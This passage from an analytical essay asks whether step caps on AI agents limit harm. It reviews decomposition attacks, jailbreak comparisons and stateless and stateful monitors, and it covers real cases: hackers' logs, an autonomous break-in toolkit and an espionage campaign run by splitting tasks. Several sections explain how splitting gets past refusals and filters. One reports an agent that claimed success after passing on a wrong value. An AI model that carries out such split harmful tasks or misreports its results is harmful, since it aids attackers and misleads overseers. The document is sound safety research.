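*Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise to the answers. A method of answering is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.105, so an answer can be at most 10.5% more likely with the manager's record than without it, and anyone who sees that answer learns very little about the manager.

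When a second query is answered with fresh noise, the factors multiply and the values of ε add. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states the general rule, called basic composition, that privacy degrades at most linearly with the number of queries, so k queries at ε each have a combined loss of at most kε. Thirty queries at ε = 0.1 add up to 3, and e^3 is about 20. Each answer still meets the original standard, but the thirty answers together can be about twenty times as likely with the manager's record as without it. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) points out that most applications use the same database for many queries.

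Simple addition can overstate the loss. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formula called advanced composition:

ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ′ is a small extra allowance for cases in which the limit ε′ doesn't hold. When ε is small, the first term dominates and the total grows roughly with the square root of k. With δ′ at one in a million, a thousand queries at 0.01 add up to 10 by the basic rule but only about 1.8 by the advanced one. For thirty queries at 0.1, though, the advanced rule gives 3.2, slightly more than the 3 from simple addition.

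These rules also cover a questioner who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) works out the exact privacy loss for such a series, and *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) finds that choosing queries this way does not worsen the bound. The calculation therefore already accounts for a directed attacker, unlike the average rates above.

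A database administrator can set a limit on total loss in advance and stop answering queries once it is reached. If the limit applies to the whole database rather than to each user, people cannot get around it by pooling their answers. A step cap sets no limit on total loss. It also sets no maximum loss per step from which to calculate one, whereas the $100 limit on each payment means that N payments cost at most N × $100.

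### Leakage through harmless answers

Information is harder to count than money. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) adapts the accounting of differential privacy to language models. It studies the *decomposition attack*, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless, then combines the results.

In one experiment, a small model tried to answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. It could consult a larger model, but a filter checked every question and reply, and the researchers chose test questions that the filter rejected. So the small model asked about less suspicious parts of each problem and worked out the answer from the replies.

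Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage as the growth in the small model's confidence in the correct answer, with more weight given to cases where it ended up confident. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the small model, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition attacks and 0.43 for PAIR, an established method that tries to get the larger model to answer the forbidden question itself. The filter raised 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack, and a typical attack had six interactions. On the chemistry questions, leakage with the same small model was 0.48 for decomposition attacks and 0.32 for PAIR, a difference that was not statistically significant.

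They then ask what a limit on each answer implies for the total. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, they prove that k answers leak at most

kε + a term for the dependence between the answers

The first part matches basic composition. The second part, the dependence term, is needed because answers can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. Suppose the code to a safe is a number from 0 to 99. One answer contains a random number from the same range, and another contains the number to add to it to get the code, dropping the hundreds digit if the sum exceeds 99. Either number alone reveals nothing about the code, so ε is zero, but anyone with both can work out the code, and the dependence term accounts for the whole leak.

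Glukhov and colleagues note that this term is zero if, for instance, the model's answers are deterministic. Their limit also assumes that the questions are fixed in advance, but the small model in their experiment could base later questions on earlier replies. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than differential privacy's against someone who chains requests and adapts each one to earlier replies.

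They also propose a defence that limits the total leak by withholding some answers. The service returns the real answer with some probability and a blank otherwise, and the probability is lower when the answer could leak more in the worst case. Suppose one answer can leak 0.5, the service allows at most 0.5 in total, and the dependence term is zero. For ten questions, each answer may leak 0.05, so the service must leave nine out of ten answers blank. For thirty questions, it can return only one in thirty. Innocent users who ask the same questions get blanks just as often, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence of this kind makes the service somewhat less useful.

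### The cost of another request

Chaining requests takes time and attention, which gives caps some value. A 1,000-step task needs 91 requests under an 11-step cap. If each request takes twenty seconds of a person's time, the task takes about half an hour, or about five and a half hours with a single-action design. This may well put off someone who is curious or playing a joke.

A per-request cap is a weak deterrent to anyone with a lot to gain. The time needed grows only in proportion to the number of requests, and half an hour is very little time to put into emptying a $500,000 account. A program can also do the work. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, the attack was automated, with one model writing the questions for another, and six interactions would be little work even for a person.

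Deterrence is irrelevant to accidental harm because nobody is trying to cause it. The extra effort falls on people doing legitimate work and can increase the risk. If the assistant spends three of its 11 steps in every run rereading notes, the 1,000-step task takes 125 runs and 1,375 steps. If the extra steps are as hazardous as the others, the risk of an out-of-scope effect rises from 63% to 75%.

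Delay is useful if someone uses it to look at the whole series. If a fraud takes a week and the firm checks its bank statement every evening, the firm has several chances to notice. But that check is a counter that spans the runs, so the fourth premise is false in this case. Someone chaining requests can also shorten the delay by running independent pieces at the same time. The attention must come from the person sending the requests, which helps if that person is a careful clerk who wants to pay the right suppliers, but not if the clerk is the thief.

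## How a long task survives being cut into short runs

A wrong payment stays wrong whatever the next run does, but a long task can continue only if the next run can find out what the earlier ones did and what is left. The second premise, that something useful survives from run to run, therefore depends on this handover. The best evidence about handovers comes from ordinary work, mostly programming, where developers split tasks up deliberately.

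### Handing over through files

Model calls are stateless, so a cut between runs changes only the text that the harness sends with the next call. The model receives whatever the earlier run left behind instead of the full history. If that includes everything needed for the rest of the task, the model can continue.

Suppose the clerk asks the office assistant to check 200 old invoices against the bank statement. Each invoice takes one step, and the cap is 11 steps per run. In each run the assistant spends one step reading its notes, one updating them and one reporting to the clerk, which leaves eight for invoices. The job takes 25 runs, so the clerk has to type "continue" 24 times.

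Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a similar arrangement for programming. It compares the agents to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The first session sets up a progress log, a record of every change to the code, and a list of the features the finished program needs. For a copy of Claude's chat website, the list had over 200 entries, all marked as failing. Each later session reads the log and the record of changes, makes some progress, and leaves working code and updated notes for the next.

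Without such preparation, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in two ways. It tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of room in the middle of a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the program to work again. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features existed and declare the job done. That session misjudged the state of the work, but it was reading that state from the code.

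The harness can keep the notes instead of the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness saves each event to a log outside the agent loop. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Developers want this because servers fail, but the same log would work just as well after a cap stopped a run. A handover also takes little skill to build. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can make a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a data file.

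### A million moves, one at a time

The most extreme division of a task so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Reasoning models from 2025 that tried to solve the whole puzzle in one go usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed beyond that.

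In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had each model call make a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the disks' current positions and the previous move. The model returned its move and the new positions, and a program copied both into the next prompt. The solution was thus a chain of more than a million one-step runs.

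Chaining alone would not have been enough, because with an error rate of even 1 in 1,000 a chain of this length is practically certain to go wrong. The researchers therefore held a vote on every move. The program collected answers from separate calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p, and all the incorrect answers agree with one another (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

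1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

where k is the required lead. Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per answer, the results are:

| Required lead | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

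These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, some moves were harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the system made every move correctly. Each move required at least three answers, so the run took over three million calls to the model.

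Short runs made this possible. Voting works only if several answers are likely to be correct from beginning to end, which becomes rare as the pieces grow. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, giving each call 10,000 moves would cost over 10,000 times as much as giving it one. A cap of one step per run would not have hindered this system at all.

The puzzle is a very favourable case, though. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model never had to work one out. A few numbers describe the puzzle's complete state, and the program could collect spare answers without affecting the disks. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve it. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan over a great many steps, and they leave finding plans to future work. In a preliminary experiment, agents that also had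 to divide up the task themselves did well at multiplying long numbers, but multiplication has a known procedure too.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into tiny steps would make AI safer, because a developer can restrict and audit what each call sees and does. This seems right for mistakes within a single call. But the tightly restricted calls still completed a million-move task together, because the restrictions didn't cover the program that carried the disk positions from one call to the next.

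### Software built over thousands of sessions

A large piece of software is harder to hand over, because no short description covers its state. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. A script started each agent in a fresh environment with a standing file of instructions, and started a new session whenever the last one ended. Each session was a single run with no memory of the others.

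The agents shared a code repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file there, so that no other agent would pick the same one. It then did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file. Carlini also told the agents to keep progress notes up to date, and when stuck on a bug they often kept a list of failed approaches.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on a PC, and it fails on some projects. The programs it produces are also less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler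 software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison.

An average session cost about $10 and added about 50 lines to the final program. It also processed around a million tokens of input, so it probably took far more than 11 steps. The project is good evidence that a task can be much longer than any of its runs, but weaker evidence about how short those runs can be.

Chaining may require runs of some minimum length. Carlini found that a fresh agent takes significant time to orient itself, especially in a large project. If that takes 15 steps, an agent capped at 11 never starts the work, and chaining fails. However, a step cap doesn't limit the length of the first prompt. If a harness pastes the notes into that prompt, as the puzzle program did with the disk positions, the agent needs no steps to read them.

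Later projects have been larger. François-Xavier Martin (2026), in *What a User Story Actually Costs in a Dark Code Factory*, describes an application of 861,601 lines built between March and July 2026. The work was divided into 696 user stories, which are short descriptions of something a user should be able to do, averaging about 1,200 lines each. OpenAI says its own engineers also break a large goal into small blocks for the coding agent Codex to build, with a proposed change to the code at the end of a task.

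In September 2026 a team of agents applied this kind of division to mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days of largely autonomous work. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents took part, and describes how 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database later reproduced the result.

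Computer-checked proofs are unusually easy to hand over. An agent can use a theorem that another agent has proved, knowing only that the checker accepted the proof. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem also had a published proof to follow. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof, identifies Anthropic's as the version in a 1995 exposition. The compiler agents similarly had GCC as a model of what a finished compiler does. In each case, someone already knew what a correct result would look like, although filling in the details of Fermat's Last Theorem is much harder than moving disks.

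### Splitting as official advice

Some companies advise customers who reach a limit to split the task. Glean, which sells AI agents for use within companies, stops scheduled runs after about 30 minutes. Glean's *Agent execution limits* suggests replacing an agent that writes a whole report with separate agents for each section, each on its own schedule. With six sections, the customer gets up to three hours of agent time instead of half an hour.

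That limit is on time rather than steps, but Glean also caps the number of tool calls in a run. To stay under that cap, it advises doing more with each call, for example by fetching many records with one query. When a conversation nears its maximum size, customers can manually carry the work over by asking for a summary and pasting it into a new conversation.

This is a legitimate use of the product. Glean caps tool calls for reasons of cost, speed and output quality, and an agent that does a sixth of the work in each run meets all three aims. The cap isn't meant to limit how much a customer does in a day. A firm that relied on the 30-minute limit for safety would be using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and would have little human oversight as a backup. Scheduled runs can't wait for a user's confirmation, so they can change data only with tools that an administrator has allowed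 to run without it.

### Tasks that are hard to cut

Carlini's agents had trouble dividing up one task, building Linux. When they were fixing failures in a test suite, each agent could take a different failure. But building Linux was one giant task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only a random selection, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files.

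The trouble there came from working in parallel. A single series of runs could presumably have fixed the bugs one after another, only more slowly. A step cap only forces a task to be split into consecutive runs, which is easier than dividing it among parallel ones. A task would be hard to split this way if something were lost between runs.

Notes may not be enough to resume a task that depends on a live connection. If an agent is negotiating a price with a supplier by phone and the call ends with the run, notes can't restore the call, and the supplier may have decided to sell to somebody else. The interruption matters less if the agent can reconnect, as with a website that requires a new login. It may not matter at all if another program keeps the connection open. For instance, a phone system could put the supplier on hold until the next run begins.

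Tasks that need fast reactions are also harder to split into short runs. If a machine needs a correction within two seconds of a fault, and a new run takes ten seconds to start and read its notes, a fault during that gap won't be corrected in time. The cap prevents an agent from controlling the machine only if the critical period is longer than one run and the agent can't leave an ordinary program running to make the corrections. A ten-second gap wouldn't disrupt most paperwork, programming or fraud.

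The obstacle developers report is that some of their understanding is hard to write down. Someone who has spent a day looking for a fault knows which explanations feel unlikely, but may not think to note it. Similarly, Anthropic says that when shortening an agent's history, it is difficult to know in advance which parts later steps will need. This fits Mittal's finding that agents made more errors with a shortened history. Anthropic's *Onboarding Claude Code like a new developer* quotes an experienced developer's warning that Claude's plans and to-do lists don't persist across sessions. Written background does persist, but somebody has to maintain it, and most developers don't.

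New ideas may be especially hard to pass from one session to the next. Repocharts' *A Mechanical Engineer Quit Big Tech to Build With AI Agents* (2026) describes an engineer who built a calculator for physics problems in over a thousand agent sessions and had to correct the agents constantly on the program's novel core logic. The cuts between sessions may not have caused this, since the agents might have needed as much correction in one long session.

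The same doubt applies to the compiler. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, perhaps because no agent understood how the whole program fitted together. But Carlini also thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Automatic tests that stopped changes from breaking existing code were part of the remedy. They supplied some of the missing understanding, because an agent that doesn't know why a line of code matters can still learn that it does when a test fails.

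How much a cut harms the work also depends on the model. According to a later Anthropic post on harness design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be its memory limit. Summarising the conversation didn't fix this, but starting a fresh agent with a written handover did, though it made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and added some delay. The problem was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so the developers dropped the fresh starts. Opus 4.6 then worked coherently for over two hours on a music program without dividing the job into stages.

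So cutting the work up improved the older model's result, whereas for the newer models it is more of a nuisance. That is a reason for developers to dislike low caps, but it doesn't suggest that newer models are worse at picking up where an earlier run stopped.

### The cost of starting fresh every time

If carried state lets a task continue, a developer could delete that state after every run. This causes little trouble when each task fits into one run, as paying a week's invoices does. The clerk would have to write "pay last week's invoices" instead of "now last week's". For longer tasks, the reset blocks both useful and harmful work. The assistant that was checking 200 invoices would start again at the first one in every run and never get past the eleventh.

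A full reset also prevents an agent from learning from earlier runs. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and revises the memories so that later sessions go better. A firm that wiped everything would lose this and any record of the firm's preferences. But it would also close off one way for a hostile instruction in an email, or notes that nobody approved, to reach a later run.

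Forgetting can be dangerous in its own right. An assistant with no record of past payments may pay the same invoice twice.

Often the developer can't remove all carried state without throwing away the result. Each session on Carlini's compiler built on the code left by the last, so restoring the original empty store after each of the nearly 2,000 sessions would have left him with only first attempts. A developer can usually clear the conversation and the notes, but an agent may still work out from the code or the bank statement how far the job has got.

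As a compromise, a firm could let only certain records pass between runs, such as a list of paid invoices that a manager can read. The assistant could use the list to avoid paying an invoice twice, but a dishonest clerk could also use it to see which false invoices the assistant had already paid and which to submit next.

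## When the user splits the task

A dishonest clerk can write down each answer and combine the results later, so the assistant doesn't need to keep any records. Most research on users who split tasks this way concerns tasks that a model would refuse if given them whole.

### Splitting and jailbreaking

In the decomposition attack that Glukhov and colleagues studied, the attacker combines the answers to harmless-looking requests into something the model would have refused to provide. The attack works only if each request passes any check the service applies to it alone and the answers together give the attacker enough information. Requesting the two salary totals that reveal a manager's pay is a decomposition attack with two requests.

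A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a *multi-turn jailbreak*, the attacker starts a conversation on an innocent subject and gradually steers it towards the forbidden content. If this succeeds, at least one answer is itself forbidden, and a reviewer who reads that answer can recognise it. A decomposition attack is easy to confuse with a multi-turn jailbreak because it also takes several messages, but it can succeed even if the service allows every answer.

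Glukhov and colleagues use this difference to define two kinds of adversary, each scored differently. A *security adversary*, such as someone attempting a jailbreak, scores 1 if an answer belongs to a set of forbidden outputs and 0 otherwise. An *inferential adversary* is scored by how much it learns about a forbidden subject from the exchange. A model that never produced a forbidden output would defeat every security adversary but could still help an inferential one.

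If a service keeps sessions short by clearing the history after every request, a multi-turn jailbreak becomes harder because it builds on the conversation so far. This doesn't hinder a user who already planned to open a new session for each piece of the task.

### A strong model and a weak one

Most later experiments use the setup from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The attacker has access to a frontier model that is very capable but refuses harmful requests, and a weaker model that usually complies. Many harmful tasks have a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so the attacker gives the hard part to the frontier model and the harmful part to the weaker one.

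In Jones and colleagues' main test, the task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone can download, succeeded 2% of the time, mostly because it couldn't write the program. With the task divided between them, the two models succeeded 43% of the time. When Llama did both parts of the divided task, it succeeded only 3.3% of the time. Dividing the work therefore helped little unless a stronger model did the hard part.

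For tasks with no obvious way to split them, the weak model wrote related but harmless tasks and used the frontier model's solutions as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, this raised Mixtral 8x7B's success rate from 11% to 22%. Success usually rose when either model was stronger, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) has since studied this effect with 600 harmful goals.

These rates depend on how GPT-4 judged whether each program worked, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks. Jones and colleagues also made little effort to jailbreak the frontier models, and they acknowledge that a good jailbreak might have outperformed their combinations on some tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attacker has any reason to prefer splitting the task.

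### Questions that models refuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) directly compared splitting with jailbreaks in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They first needed new questions, because an attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will answer when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the set of dangerous-knowledge questions from which Glukhov and colleagues had drawn theirs.

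A useful question had to be one that weak models got wrong, models with strong safety training refused, and a strong model willing to answer could get right. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be harder and more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong, compliant models agreed about the answer, then dropped every question that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet would answer, which left 1,227. Finally, they removed questions that two weaker models could answer, which left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates.

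The filters made the set small. They also defined the correct answer to each question as the one on which three models agreed, without an expert's answer key. The questions still seem to measure knowledge of biology. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on the new set had a correlation of 0.94 with a measure of general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for scores on WMDP.

Each attack could make at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. In the decomposition attack, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, split the question and then chose an answer from the replies. In an improved version, the researchers used more pieces and first trained the small model on 700 examples of how to split harmless exam questions. The table gives the *misuse rate*, the percentage of questions answered correctly. For jailbreaks, it shows the most successful of the four methods that Brown and colleagues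 tried on each model.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Earlier decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
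| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

GPT-5 had the lowest misuse rate when asked directly and the largest gap between splitting and jailbreaking. It refused many of the pieces, answering only 48%, but the attack could succeed without all the answers. For four of the seven models, an ordinary jailbreak worked at least as well as the improved decomposition. The comparison slightly favors jailbreaking, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which of the four jailbreaks would work best.

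Splitting is plausibly most useful against models that are hard to jailbreak. A jailbreak has to get an obviously harmful question past the model's training, which is harder when the training is better, whereas a user who splits the task never asks that question. If this is right, splitting will become the better option as developers make jailbreaks harder, although seven models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence for a trend.

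When Brown and colleagues split ordinary WMDP questions, which the models answered anyway, accuracy was lower than when they asked directly. The higher scores on refused questions therefore don't come from the extra thinking that many small questions might encourage. They also wrote 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way, and splitting raised scores less on these, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

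### Recognising the pieces

A service could try to recognise the pieces even if the model answers them. Brown and colleagues mixed pieces of the refused questions with pieces of ordinary WMDP questions and tested whether a filter could tell them apart. They report the *AUC*, the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

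Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the data, its scores rose to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. The training data included examples made by the same attack it had to detect, and a real service would rarely know an attacker's method so well.

More training can't solve all of this, because some pieces of a split task are word for word what a biology student might ask. A filter that checks only one such piece has no sign of harmful intent to detect.

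Here, Llama Guard was a *stateless monitor*, which judges each request alone. A *stateful monitor* also uses earlier requests. Brown and colleagues built one that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's history and gives them together to a model, which judges whether the user is an attacker. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model.

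The larger model was worse than the trained filter at judging single prompts but better at judging a collection. This suggests that the useful information is in how the pieces relate, and that a monitor needs some general ability to detect it. False alarms still rose considerably when an attacker hid the pieces among many harmless requests. The method also requires the service to know that the requests come from one user, which an attacker can prevent by using several accounts.

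### Splitting tasks for agents

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents that can act, rather than only answer exam questions, using a set of tasks called DecompBench. The agents worked in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. The 253 harmful tasks include falsifying audit records, committing financial crime and stealing data, and a typical task involves two or three of these systems.

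GPT-4o, a 2024 model, split each task into three to nine pieces, six on average. An agent received either the whole task in one request or the pieces one after another. When it received pieces, the researchers cleared the conversation history after each one, as if each came from a different account. Only changes to the simulated company, such as a file or a database row, carried over from one piece to the next.

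Kothamasu and colleagues checked whether the pieces looked harmless by showing each of the 1,522 pieces to three filter models, without the original task or the neighbouring pieces. Each filter labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the pieces as harmless. A person who judged a sample of 150 agreed with each filter at least 94% of the time.

The strictest filter still flagged about 53 pieces, which an attacker would have had to reword. If each came from a different task, a fifth of all tasks had a flagged piece. The filters checked only the wording of each request, and some pieces looked harmless because the revealing details were in a file the request mentioned. A filter that also checked what the agent was about to read or write might have flagged more of them.

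The table shows how often each agent refused and how often it completed every part of the harmful task, in percent. For the split tasks, refusing any one piece counts as a refusal.

| Agent's model | Refused whole task | Refused a piece | Completed whole task | Completed split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
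| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Five of the seven agents never completed a harmful task given whole, but completed between 43% and 68% of the split ones. When a split task failed, it was usually because of an ordinary mistake, such as a malformed command. Refusals contributed to at most 32% of any agent's failures.

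Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest closed models in the test, did worse at the split tasks than smaller models in the same families. They refused more pieces, which explains part of the difference. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to overthinking, based on their reading of the run records. Relying on overthinking as a safeguard would be risky, because a model that fails this way has not detected the attack, and its successor may be better at the work.

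Splitting seems to have helped Qwen3-Coder-30B not only by avoiding refusals but also by making the tasks easier. This agent refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks but completed only 16% of them, so most of its failures were not refusals. Its success rate doubled when the tasks were split. Brown and colleagues found that splitting lowered accuracy on questions a model was willing to answer, so this benefit may be limited to long practical tasks. The other six agents refused about nine in ten whole tasks, so splitting probably helped them more by getting around refusals.

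Some split tasks failed because they had been split. In one, the agent had to get information from three employees in turn. It misread one reply and passed the wrong value on to every later piece, yet it reported success throughout. The same thing happens to honest users who divide their work, and an attacker who checked the results between pieces could have caught the error.

### Splitting in practice

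In August 2026 Cisco's security research group, Talos, described logs from hackers' own machines that recorded what the hackers had typed into coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The hackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way around the models' safeguards. Axios adds that some hackers opened a new session mid-task to get around them. But simpler methods were often enough. One of the most common was claiming to own the computers under attack, which models frequently accepted without proof. The sample consists of hackers careless enough to leak their logs, and Talos doesn't report how often each method appeared, so we can't infer what share of misuse involves splitting.

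The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins from the first survey of a target to lasting access with no human action in between. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, none of which had the whole objective, and 15 written procedures that each covered one stage. Talos found that the operators had broken into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that a model had objected.

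Another hacker did the opposite, using just two very long sessions in which an agent carried out more than 4,200 tool actions against live video and AI services. The hacker called the work a hacking competition. At one action per step, an 11-step cap would have split these sessions into more than 380 requests. This hacker often supplied only a goal or an occasional hint, and might have lost patience with sending so many requests, but a short script could have sent "continue" each time the agent reached the cap.

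A long conversation can also work against the attacker. One user asked for a tool to overload websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. Over time, the user's questions revealed that the "home network" included nearly 2,000 other people's televisions. The model objected more and more strongly, but it had already built the basic tool. It could object only because the earlier messages were in its history. If a developer clears the history after every capped run to prevent drift or confusion, the model also loses this evidence of what the user is doing.

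The best-documented case of splitting is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a handful. The attackers built a framework that divided each operation into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried it out without the context that would have shown the operation's purpose. The framework tracked the attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and collected the results from many sessions.

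Besides splitting the task, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic describes the combination as a jailbreak. The published account does not show how far either tactic would have got alone.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. At its peak, the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second. No single task was enough to reveal the campaign, and Anthropic eventually detected it from the sustained activity. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the accounts as it found them.

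Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated now works this way, from state services to lone individuals. Free software that anyone can download reproduces much of the framework.

Some people split a harmful task without meaning to evade anything. Brown and colleagues cite the attacker who asked ChatGPT several separate factual questions before setting off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Most people use chatbots this way, whatever they are planning, so a service can't treat a series of small questions as suspicious in itself.

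### What a step cap would have changed

All these experiments test refusals and filters. None varies a step cap, so they don't directly measure what a cap would prevent, but they do give a good idea of how long the pieces are.

In the tests by Brown and colleagues, each piece is a question and its answer, which is a single-step run: one model call with no tools. The whole attack takes at most twelve such runs. Jones and colleagues needed one to three calls to the frontier model. Even the tightest possible cap, one step per request, would have allowed all these attacks.

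The pieces in DecompBench are longer because the agent has to use tools. Running one model through all the split tasks, one at a time, took about 36 hours, or 85 seconds per piece, including the time to restore the simulated company between tasks. If a step takes at least five seconds, the average piece took no more than 17 steps. A cap of 25 steps would have interrupted few pieces of average length or less, though some pieces were surely longer.

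A lower cap would have interrupted more of the pieces, but the attacker could have asked the agent to continue, since the files and database rows from the interrupted run were still there. Even if the agent could take only one action per request, a task of six such pieces would have required only about a hundred requests.

The DecompBench agents worked under a step limit. Kothamasu and colleagues list reaching it as one of eight causes of failure, typically after an agent had repeated the same error many times. In one case the agent kept sending a badly formed command to the database until it ran out of steps, so the harmful records never appeared. The cap may have prevented harm there, since the agent might eventually have got the command right, but an attacker who noticed the failure could have sent the piece again.

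A low cap may even make splitting harder to notice. If a service allows 200 steps per request, most honest users will send a long task whole, and a user who splits one stands out a little. If it allows only 11, everyone has to split long tasks, and the provider may advise customers to do this, so an attacker who splits a task is following the normal pattern of use.

### How much help the attacker gets

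Splitting a task takes some understanding of it. A user who knows which questions to ask and how the answers fit together may already know most of what the task requires. In that case the model adds little, so stopping it with a cap or a filter does little to reduce the risk.

Brown and colleagues measure this with *misuse uplift*, the misuse rate with the strong model's help minus the rate the weak model achieves alone:

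uplift = rate of the attack − rate of the weak model

The rise in GPT-5's misuse rate from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates the benefit to an attacker, because refusals count as wrong answers. WMDP questions have four choices, so a person who guesses would get 25% right. The weak model scored close to that, so the uplift was about 26 percentage points, roughly half of what the comparison with direct questions suggests.

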